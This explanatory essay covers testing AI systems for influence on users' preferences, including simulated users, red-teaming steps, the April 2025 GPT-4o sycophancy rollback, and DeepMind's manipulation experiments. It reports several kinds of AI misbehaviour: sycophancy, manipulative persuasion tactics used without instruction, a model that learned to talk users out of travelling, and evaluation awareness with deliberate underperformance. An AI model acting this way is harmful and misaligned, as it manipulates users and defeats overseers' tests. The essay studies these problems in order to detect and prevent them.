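- Include the new assistant's instructions, so that the simulator can adapt to its style.

Researchers trained simulators on shoppers' conversations with nine footwear assistants and tested them with four other assistants. The table shows how much total word count varied between simulated users, relative to the variation between real users.

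| Simulator | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | 1.76 | 3.52 | 7.19 |
| Fixed label, with the assistant's instructions | 1.28 | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| State updated each turn | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| State updated each turn, with the assistant's instructions | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

With one very terse assistant, real shoppers wrote 11.7 words per message, the standard simulator 25.4 and the fully corrected one 11.8. The correction gives testers somewhat less control, since they can specify an impatient user but can't guarantee that the user will become frustrated. It also leaves other faults. On general chat logs, a simulator with an updated state wrote highly detailed requests in 21% of conversations, compared with 11.5% for real users. Matching a change in taste over months is also much harder than matching the length and mood of short conversations.

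### From one choice to a preference shift

A simulation that predicts a single choice needs a person's present tastes, her options and a rule that connects the two. One that predicts a preference shift must also correctly model how each exposure changes her tastes, how long the change lasts and how the system responds to her new choices. Estimating how much of the shift the system caused requires a second simulation without the system.

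Small errors in a simulation's rule for how tastes change are hard to detect early. If a woman picks cycling over football 50% of the time and her feed raises this by half a percentage point a week, a simulation that raises it by 1.5 points will be only one point too high after the first week. Even 10,000 real picks have a margin of error of about one point, so a one-week test could easily miss the mistake. After 26 weeks, the simulation will predict 89% when the true figure is 63%.

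A simulated user also needs a way to store new tastes. In SocioVerse2, the population is generally fixed at the start, and a person's memory covers her last eight steps by default. Unless the researcher adds storage for it, a taste acquired earlier can survive only through its effect on those recent actions or on her surroundings, such as the accounts she follows. Li and colleagues propose giving simulated people an explicit network of beliefs and their causes, so that researchers can change one belief and check whether the beliefs that depend on it change too. Such a network could also help researchers distinguish a new liking for cycling from a new belief that cycling cures back pain.

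The baseline branch, which has no feed, needs as much care. Real people take up cycling because of friends, good weather or a new job, but a simulated user whose only input is a feed has no such reasons to change. If her tastes don't change in the baseline, researchers will attribute every change in the other branch to the feed. At the end, they should offer users in both branches the same full menu to avoid mistaking a difference in options for a difference in taste.

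The trial by Kirk and colleagues would be a good test of simulated users. A convincing simulation would use a model that was not trained on the published results, and would still reproduce the findings that people enjoyed relationship-seeking chatbots less over time, became sadder about parting from them, and responded differently to cold chatbots.

### Hypotheses and decisions

Even unrealistic simulated users can reveal a problem, as they did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Harmful behaviour in a simulation gives a developer reason to investigate. If none appears, that is weaker evidence of safety, because the simulated users may lack the weakness that the system would exploit.

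Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many designs, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Companies can also test a simulator on their own past experiments. *AlignUSER* (2026) does this with 55 earlier trials on a food recommendation platform, but the outcome is the number of pages people visit, which measures engagement, not taste.

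Decisions demand more, especially when the people affected have no say in the simulation. For a workshop in April 2026, Luo, Arora and Guirado, in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026), proposed three preconditions:

1. *Do not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs.* Historical records may themselves reflect discrimination, so developers should also check results against what the communities report, and state what the model can't capture.
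2. *Do not simulate populations without their participation.* People should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and be able to contest its interpretation afterwards.
3. *Do not simulate without accountability.* The record should name who made each important choice, someone other than the commissioning party should control validation, and affected people should have a way to challenge the result.

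These conditions concern public policy, but they would also suit a company that simulates how teenagers respond to a companion chatbot. Teenagers might point out outcomes that the engineers hadn't thought to measure, and an independent group could check the simulation before the company used it to justify a release. Meeting the conditions would take time, which removes part of the appeal of a fast, cheap test. Nor would meeting them guarantee accurate forecasts, since an open, well-documented simulation can still predict an effect incorrectly.

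Luo and colleagues warn that a good model of human behaviour can also help people manipulate others. If a simulation could reliably predict which replies make users dependent on a chatbot, a company could use it to avoid those replies or to find more of them.

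## Red-teaming and other tests before release

Before release, a company can red-team the finished system, which means deliberately probing it for harmful behaviour. Either people or other models can do the probing. Companies combine red-teaming with fixed sets of test questions, written risk assessments and short trials on a small share of users. Most of these tests examine how the system behaves rather than how it affects the people using it, so a system can pass them and still change its users' preferences.

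### From a worry to a test

Suppose a company worries that its assistant makes people less willing to make peace after a quarrel, as the sycophantic chatbot did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A red-team test could go like this:

1. *Choose the harm.* Two graders should be able to agree on the definition, such as telling a user she was right when her own account shows that she broke a promise.
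2. *Write a scenario.* A test for misuse needs an attacker with a goal. This one needs an ordinary user, say a woman who skipped her sister's wedding and hopes to hear that it was fine.
3. *Probe.* A single message may expose open flattery. Over ten turns, the tester can get upset, repeat the question or admit awkward details, and see whether the assistant gives way.
4. *Grade the transcripts.* People or a judge model compare each reply with the definition.
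5. *Fix the fault and test again.* The second round needs new scenarios as well as the old ones, because a fix may only move the problem. When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about failed bookings, their model learned to talk users out of travelling.

Graders also need something to compare the replies with. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how experts test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They divide the scenario into stages, summarise what a person could find at each stage with the internet alone, and look for anything the model adds. For the quarrel, the company could compare the replies with those of its previous assistant. It could also retell the story from the sister's side, because an assistant that tells both sisters they were right is probably agreeing with whoever is speaking.

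Grading for rare faults takes a lot of human work. In an invented example, 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge model flags 90% of the harmful replies and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, the model flags 90 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so a person has to read about twelve flagged replies to find each harmful one.

### Five kinds of test

| Test | What it can reveal about preferences | What it can miss |
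|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | Attempts to flatter or steer users, including kinds nobody had listed | Whether the attempts work, especially on people unlike the testers |
| Automated testers | Similar attempts, across thousands of long conversations | Reactions that the simulated users lack |
| Fixed test sets | Whether a known fault is more common in a new version | Faults outside the set, or ones that depend on a user's history |
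| Structured impact assessment | A plausible route from a design to a change in users | Whether the change happens, and how large it is |
| Short trial on a small share of users | Immediate changes in what people choose or rate higher | Slow or rare changes, and whether users would want them |

An expert can notice something that no one thought to measure. But she is hired to be suspicious, and she can't learn from a few days of testing what a year of flattery would do to someone lonely. Automated testers cover more cases, but they have the weaknesses of simulated users described earlier.

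Fixed test sets make versions of a model easy to compare, since every version answers the same questions. The forum posts that Cheng and colleagues used to measure sycophancy could serve as such a set. But a low score can mislead. Notes about a user can make a model more agreeable, so a test without them could understate sycophancy in an assistant that remembers its users. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of weapons risks.

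A structured impact assessment can begin before there is anything to test. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify possible severe risks, work out the steps by which a model could cause each one, and test for the abilities those steps require. If the model has them, staff add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The same exercise might trace how rewarding a feed for watch time could lead to late-night viewing, and then to users who no longer enjoy anything slower. Engineers can use the written path to decide what to measure, but the exercise covers only the paths someone thinks of.

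Under the framework, staff must also repeat the assessment for a new version of a released model if it has gained new capabilities or become materially better, and that gain could undermine the earlier case for release. An update that only makes an assistant more flattering might not require this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update of that kind in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The company explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in a longer post that describes its training stages.

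The update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither post estimates how much each change contributed.

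Before release, the update went through several kinds of test and generally did well in the offline ones, which use prepared questions rather than real users. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. Neither focused on well-meaning users asking for personal advice, for example about a marriage.

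OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, the testers did not explicitly mention it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

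The company had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions, and it relied on the numbers. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, staff tried to reduce this behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

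In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities. In the second, OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and announced changes to its process:

- Problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, can block a release even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
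- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers, who give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

### Testing with the signal used in training

The A/B test may well have accurately measured whether people liked the new version, and they apparently did. The mistake was to treat their approval as evidence that the version was good for them, when the model had been trained partly to win approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable". In a trial that collects ratings, the users are the evaluators, so the same quirks distort both the training and the test.

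Recruiting more people would not have helped. In the earlier example with invented ratings, encouraging only the vulnerable 2% produced a slightly higher average rating than giving everyone sound advice. A large trial would detect this difference, which a small one might miss, so designers would choose the harmful version with more confidence.

A trial is an independent check only if it records something the training didn't reward. Independent readers who don't know which version gave the advice could judge whether it was sound, or the company could ask users a week later what they had done about the quarrel. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than an instant thumbs-up when people tire of flattery, as they did of the relationship-seeking chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It is less useful if they come to depend on the flattery, because the later ratings come from people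 the assistant has already changed.

Giving testers' impressions more weight also risks blocking good updates. Neither of OpenAI's posts states how often testers call an update slightly off. If they do so for most updates, including good ones, a company that always deferred to them would release very little. A better response to a vague complaint is to design a specific test. OpenAI might have been able to measure what made the testers uneasy by asking the model a few dozen questions about personal conflicts before the release.

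### A threshold for manipulation

Some developers now test directly whether a model can change people's minds. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework, published that September, and kept it in the April 2026 version. A model reaches the threshold if someone could use it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. It also sets a lower "alert threshold" to flag models that may reach the full one before their next assessment.

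Google classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, in which someone deliberately manipulates people at scale. Its threshold therefore isn't designed for an assistant that gradually changes its users' tastes because training rewarded it for doing so. Google has other safety practices for less severe risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) likewise lists harmful manipulation among the dual-use capabilities it assesses, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

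For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, the main test was an experiment with 610 people in the UK. In it, 421 people talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. The chatbots changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards on most measures, which included willingness to sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. Google DeepMind concluded that the model did not come near the alert threshold, though the published results don't include a number for that threshold.

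### Trying harder and succeeding more

In March 2026 the company published a much larger set of experiments on the same model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. A third of the participants read one-sided cards. The rest had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly promoting one option. For half of this second group, the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises. For the other half, it was given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

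| Topic | Chatbots compared with cards | Told to manipulate, compared with given only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots strengthened more views, changed more minds and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Investment | Both strengthened more views, changed more minds and led more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more views, otherwise no significant difference |
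| Food supplements | The manipulative chatbot changed more minds, while the other strengthened fewer views | Changed more minds |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was instructed to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it wasn't. A company that counted only tactics would have rated the chatbot instructed to manipulate as much more dangerous, although the two were about equally persuasive. Measuring only persuasion would have missed that the model sometimes used these tactics without being told to.

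Particular tactics didn't reliably work either. Appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less change in people's views, and maligning other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting. A judge model counted the tactics, and Akbulut and colleagues checked it against more than 5,000 human annotations. They validated it only on policy conversations, so they did not count tactics in the other two areas.

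The supplement study comes closest to testing a preference. People rated their preference between two products before and after the conversation, and could give up part of their bonus for a short trial of their choice. But both products were invented for the study, so nobody had an established liking for either, and a new belief about side effects could explain a change of mind. The chatbots had no significant effect on how many people paid for the trial.

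Success on one topic did not predict success on another, and results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test in one country on one topic is therefore weak evidence about a product that people use in many countries and for many purposes. Results also depend on what the chatbots are compared with. The cards about supplements, presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the chatbots seemed weak on that topic. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

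### One model, two impressions

Other tests check whether a model will agree to manipulate people. For *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models agreed to almost none of these requests, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost all of them, without any tricks to get round its safeguards. When Kowal and colleagues ran the same test in August 2025, earlier models from all three companies nearly always attempted persuasion on controversial and conspiratorial topics, but less often on plainly harmful ones.

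Google's own report gives a different impression of Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers sent a similar, slightly earlier version about 75,000 prompts on topics including extremism and harm to democracy, and found that few of the replies overall were overtly harmful. Both results can be right, because the share of bad replies depends on the prompts. A large set may contain many that a model can easily answer harmlessly, whereas Kowal and colleagues chose requests that a careful model should refuse. The two groups also counted different things, since a classifier may not flag an attempt to persuade as overtly harmful. Neither test included people whose views could change.

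### One user in ten thousand

A well-designed test can still include too few users to detect a rare harm. If a share p of users will come to harm, the chance that a random sample of n users includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 in 10,000 and 3,000 independent test users, this is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%.

| Independent users tested | Chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
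| 421 (as many as talked to a chatbot in the Gemini 3 Pro study) | 96% |
| 3,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

For a product with 500 million weekly users, a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 would reach 50,000 people. If none of the 3,000 users in a trial is harmed, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to 500,000 people harmed.

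These figures assume that testers recognise every case. If they spot only half, the chance of finding nothing among 3,000 users rises to 86%. The figures also assume 3,000 different people. If the harm depends on who the user is, 30 testers who each hold 100 conversations count as 30 users and will miss it 99.7% of the time. The same goes for simulated users that all react alike.

Finding a case doesn't show that the system caused it. Suppose 10 users in 10,000 would stop seeing their friends over a given period anyway, and an assistant raises that to 11. In a trial with 3,000 people in each group, the company should expect about 3 cases without the assistant and 3.3 with it, a difference too small to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, the company would need about 1.6 million people in each group. A short trial can't detect an induced shift this rare,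 even one that happens quickly.

### Looking for examples

Red-teamers can fairly reply to this arithmetic that their job is to find examples of harm, not measure its rate, so they look where harm is likely. Suppose everyone at risk belongs to a group that makes up 1 in 200 of the population, such as people who have recently lost a partner, and the harm affects 1 in 50 of that group. A test with 150 people from the group has a 95% chance of including someone affected, compared with about 1.5% for 150 random users. An expert who knows how grief affects people may need even fewer participants, because she can work out which conversations to try.

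A single example can also be enough to act on. If an assistant tells a grieving man to cut off contact with his children, engineers can start fixing the problem without knowing how many others have received the same advice.

The defence is sound, but it limits what a company can claim afterwards. One bad transcript is enough to disprove the claim that the assistant never behaves that way, while a hundred clean ones show only that particular testers found nothing in the scenarios they tried and the hours they spent. An outsider would have to know who the testers were, what they were looking for and how long their conversations lasted to judge whether that is reassuring. A company needs a representative sample of use to claim that harm is rare, and red-team results are deliberately unrepresentative. If testers found bad replies in 5% of their conversations, the rate among ordinary users could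 be far lower, or higher if the testers had overlooked a common situation.

Tests like Google DeepMind's suggest a stronger argument, that a model which achieves little when told to manipulate people presumably achieves little by accident. That argument would cover harms no tester had imagined, because it depends on the model's ability and not on a list of scenarios. But it holds only if the instructions bring out the model's full ability. Akbulut and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they do, since asking for manipulation often made the model no more persuasive. A model trained on the reactions of millions of users might have learned methods that no prompt would bring out. The argument also covers only the kind of encounter tested, which in these studies was one conversation with a stranger about an assigned policy or an invented product.

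## Judging which changes in preference are acceptable

A company may correctly predict that a new assistant will make its users more interested in AI companionship, as the relationship-seeking chatbots did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It still has to decide whether that is a reason against releasing the assistant. Asking users may not settle this, because people who have changed may be glad of it, while people who have not may dread it.

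In the 2024 paper that introduced Bob and the clickbait reader, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore this and help her order fast food. The assistant can respect her earlier wish or her present one. If its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, it might also have soothed her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly. She would then approve of a result that would have horrified her at the start.

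### A reward function that can change

In standard reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ (theta) is her "cognitive state". This includes anything in her that affects how she scores the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both her situation and her cognitive state, with probabilities that depend on the action and on her current situation and cognitive state. This model is called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP).

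A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn rewards from people's behaviour and ratings can't reliably distinguish a taste from a mistaken belief or a passing mood. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change of belief alone as a change in the reward function, but they think the two are very hard to tell apart in practice.

Each reward function can score a whole course of events, including steps at which the person is in another state. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected total by R_θ. A state is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. A setting is "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable state. Bob's case is an example, because the best policy by his original scoring never shows him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to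 believe them, while the best policy by his scoring as a believer always shows them to him, even if he stops believing.

The system's designers have to choose an objective, a formula that gives every possible course of events a single score, because the mathematics alone doesn't establish which policy the system should follow. Their choice determines whose evaluations count.

### Eight objectives and an unhappy poet

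Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on several small examples, including one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In this example, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it and score each further step of that life at −10.

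| Objective | Whose scoring counts | Main weakness | What the assistant does with Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step, for that step | Rewards making people easier to please | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person at the end, for every step | Ignores all earlier objections | Encourages him until the last step, then stops |
| Initial | The person at the start, for every step | Locks in early preferences, yet can still change the person | Encourages him |
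| Natural-shift | The person as she would have been without the system | Can't improve on how she would have developed anyway | Encourages him |
| Constrained | As in real-time, but the system must leave her development unchanged | Often allows only inaction | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, for the present step only | Ignores later harm and makes the system less capable | Encourages him |
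| Privileged | One chosen state, for every step | Somebody has to choose the state | Depends on the state chosen |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every reachable state, none of which may score the policy below inaction | Often allows only inaction | Leaves him alone |

Where several policies tie for best, the last column gives the one that Carroll and colleagues consider worst.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the ambitious Derek scores each step as a poet at 10, the unhappy Derek scores it at −10, and both score any other step at 0. If the assistant encourages him, he spends the first of five steps making the change and the other four as a poet. His initial self scores this at 40, but the scores he gives at each step add up to −40. Leaving him alone scores 0 either way. The initial objective therefore favors encouraging him, while the real-time objective favors leaving him alone. The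 natural-shift objective also favors encouraging him, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

A system that serves only a person's initial wishes can still have reason to change him. Derek, for example, wants a life that turns him into somebody who doesn't want it. Carroll and colleagues point out that however unhappy he later became, the score based on his initial wishes would stay the same.

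The final objective produces its strangest policy for Derek. The system keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him, apparently so that his old ambition returns in time for the final scoring. He then approves of years that he hated at the time. With Bob, the final objective favours influence even over a single step. If the system leaves him alone, he remains a sceptic and gives it 10 at the end, but if it exposes him to conspiracy theories, he becomes a believer and gives it 100. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the standard way of training language models on human ratings, because a rater scores an answer after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already had its effect.

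The real-time objective depends on adding up scores from different versions of a person. If the sceptical Bob could score conversion at −1,000 instead of −100 to get his way, the believing Bob could raise his own score in return, and neither would have any reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues use this escalation to question whether the scores share a common scale. It also weakens the defence that Bob can't have minded conversion very much because he scored it at only −100.

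### Choosing an ideal self

The privileged objective avoids this bargaining if somebody can identify the right state. One candidate is the state in which the person is well informed and thinks clearly. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that serving such "informed preferences" would prevent many errors but do little about preferences that are unethical or harm the person who has them. The paper also considers an objective standard of well-being, such as the economist Amartya Sen's view that welfare comes from being able to exercise certain core capabilities. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences are too unstable to be the only target, and that AI should support human flourishing as users' needs and vulnerabilities change.

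A system can't meet a standard of well-being just by making people easier to please. But its designers have to decide what is good for people, and a user who disagrees may reasonably see the result as paternalistic.

Informed preferences also have a practical problem, because nobody has ever been in the ideal state that defines them. Carroll and colleagues discuss the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who would have to know everything. Franklin and colleagues add that people disagree about which conditions are ideal. Most definitions call for calm, rational reflection, but some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

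### When every self has a veto

Carroll and colleagues' unambiguously desirable objective compares each policy with inaction, without requiring an ideal self. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score for policy π, as judged by the person in state θ. A policy passes if EU_θ(π) is at least as high as EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy can beat in one state without doing worse in another. Each version of the person compares only their own totals for the policy and for inaction, so the test doesn't require adding the sceptic's scores to the believer's.

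Inaction always passes, and it may be the only policy that does. Over four steps, the sceptical Bob scores inaction at 40. A single exposure to conspiracy theories would lower his total to 3 × 10 − 100 = −70, so he vetoes it. The believing Bob scores inaction at −400 and would much prefer the exposure, but he can't overrule the veto.

Under this definition, preferences that nobody ever develops can also block a policy, because a state counts as reachable if any policy could produce it, including a manipulative one. Suppose software could either teach a pupil geometry or get him hooked on a game. If hooked, he might rate geometry below doing nothing, and that objection would block the lessons even if the software never showed anyone the game.

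*Constructive Alignment* objects that such a test would often recommend inaction in practice, and concludes that a further account of how to evaluate preference change is needed. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is conservative. They suggest that if only inaction passes, designers may need to consider whether to build the system at all.

Influence that passes can still look doubtful. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is implausible, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always falls one unit short of his target, so an assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Every version of him rates this at least as highly as the assistant doing nothing, but Carroll and colleagues still mark the result as hard to assess.

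### Identical scores, different verdicts

Carroll and colleagues also imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even on days when she will be too tired to want it. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob, with the tired Diana in place of the sceptic and the energised Diana in place of the believer.

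Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want a feed to convert Bob. No objective that uses only the scores and the rules for how people change can favor the first and reject the second, because the scores and rules are identical in the two cases. A full account of what Bob and Diana care about might include differences that the scores leave out, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect one in practice. They also leave open whether nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want some peace.

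*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes changes in a person's informed preferences from the easier problem of missing information. Correcting someone's false belief about cycling and back pain, for example, leaves their informed preferences unchanged. It is harder to decide how a system should help when those preferences do change. According to the paper, designers would have to work out which kinds of change are legitimate.

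### Preferences about preferences

Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation partly by people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. For example, someone with racist instincts may wish not to have them. Diana may wish that she liked exercise more, while the sceptical Bob would presumably hate to want conspiracy theories. These meta-preferences could explain why the cases seem different although the scores are the same.

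People also have "preference-change preferences", which are preferences about how their preferences come about. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste for opera from a friend but not from hidden messages in her music. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that unconscious changes interfere with autonomy because the person can't correctly understand why she has the new preference. On this view, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not. Covert influence would be unacceptable even if it changed someone's preferences for the better. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots shifted people's moral judgements for at least 14 days, and suggests that users may have been unaware of the influence. If they were, it would be unacceptable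 on Colburn's view.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents objected to AI that argues for a position and tries to influence users. They often wrote that the decision should be left to them or that AI should be neutral. The other 82% didn't necessarily welcome influence, since they may just not have mentioned it. Some respondents also said their general preferences shouldn't apply when the user asks for something different, so a uniform ban on influence might not suit them.

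Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If someone vaguely wishes she liked modern art but loves her evenings of television, there is little justification for designing a feed to replace her taste for television with a taste for modern art.

A system may also change a user's ordinary preferences and meta-preferences at once. An assistant could make a user fond of its company and proud of that fondness, and his meta-preferences would approve of the result. Carroll and colleagues cite the economist David George, who argues that most changes affect only ordinary preferences, and that meta-preferences can still serve as a standard as long as they don't change at the same time. That may be true of a taste in music, but it is less certain for the values of someone who has discussed them with the same assistant every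 day for years.

*Who's in Charge?* turns part of this into instructions for classifying real conversations. The classifier can record that an AI has distorted a user's values only if it finds explicit evidence that the AI caused the change. Signs of distortion include the user later feeling "talked into" a moral position or resenting having deferred to the AI. Such rules should avoid many false alarms, but they miss users whose values have changed so completely that they never regret it, which may be the worst case.

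### Asking the person afterwards

The question is older than AI, because governments also influence choices that change people. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off because of it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, spells out that the person makes this judgment after the nudge, with all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no irrational habits of thought. Nobody can meet these conditions, so the nudge's designer has to work out what the person would say.

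This already requires some contested judgements. Suppose a nudge gets someone to pay £200 a month into a pension instead of £140. If she cares much less about her retirement than about the present, the verdict on the nudge depends on whether that attitude is irrational, and economists and philosophers disagree about that. It also matters whether she is glad that somebody nudged her, not only whether she is glad of the choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

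Pettigrew is mainly concerned with nudges that change what people value. A government might nudge someone who prefers to stay child-free into adopting. She might then form a strong bond with the child and be very glad of the nudge. The nudge would pass the test, even though the government pushed her towards something she did not want and relied on the result to change her mind.

Philosophers call such events transformative experiences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes as teaching a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also changing her core preferences or goals. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that Thaler and Sunstein's test can't give a single answer in these cases, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. The same could be true of a feed that might turn someone into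 either a devoted cyclist or a devoted birdwatcher.

An obvious fix is to ask people both before and after the change. That would rule out the nudge to adopt, but Pettigrew argues that it isn't enough. An invented example shows one way it could fail. Someone rates becoming a parent at 6 and staying child-free at 5. Parenthood would make her less satisfied in general, so she would then rate the two lives at 2 and 1. She would prefer parenthood both times, but she would have given up a life she rated at 5 for one she rates at 2.

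Pettigrew's alternative treats a decision as made for all of a person's selves together. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* compares this to a moral duty to give some weight to both past and future selves. In the invented example, equal weights on the earlier and later self give parenthood a score of (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4. Staying child-free scores 5 whatever the weights, because her values don't change, so the nudge fails. But with 80% of the weight on her earlier self, parenthood scores (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 2) = 5.2 and the nudge passes.

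The result therefore depends on the weights, and Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear how to set them when a person faces a series of decisions. A company that sells an assistant would also have an incentive to give more weight to the selves who like the assistant.

### Rules for how preferences form

All these tests judge a change by somebody's approval. *Constructive Alignment* also regulates the process of change. It adds four requirements to the caps on preference change described earlier:

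- *Inner coherence.* People have passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. A system should not set these persistently against one another.
- *Reflective endorsement.* At the end of the period, the person should not think that some readily available alternative would have been better.
- *Epistemic integrity.* A system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs on which preferences depend. This does not apply to moral disagreements.
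- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Some of these criteria would fail on their own. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he endorses his conversion, so reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective. Coherence wouldn't rule out a fanatic whose wants, commitments and values all agree. But epistemic integrity would protect Bob, because conspiracy theories give him false beliefs, and the cap on sudden change might protect him too.

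The requirements can also conflict. Correcting a false belief may leave someone torn between an old habit and a new goal, which improves accuracy but reduces coherence. The paper leaves open how to measure each quantity and how much change to allow, and describes these as questions that involve moral as well as factual judgements.

### Teaching and therapy

Teachers and therapists are supposed to change people, so a standard that forbids their ordinary work is too strict. The table applies the main proposals to a pupil who finds mathematics boring and a patient who defends a harmful way of thinking.

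| Standard | The bored pupil | The patient |
|---|---|---|
| No reachable self scores it below inaction | Blocks lessons if he would score free time higher | Blocks treatment for as long as he would score it below no treatment |
| The person's own meta-preferences | Allow lessons if he would like to enjoy mathematics | Allow treatment if he wishes he thought differently |
| The person understands how he is changing | Allows open teaching | Allows therapy that the therapist explains |
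| Approval afterwards | Allows lessons he is later glad of | Allows treatment he is later glad of, but also successful indoctrination |
| A cap on change compared with a human professional | Allows about as much change as a good tutor would cause | Allows about as much change as a good therapist would cause |

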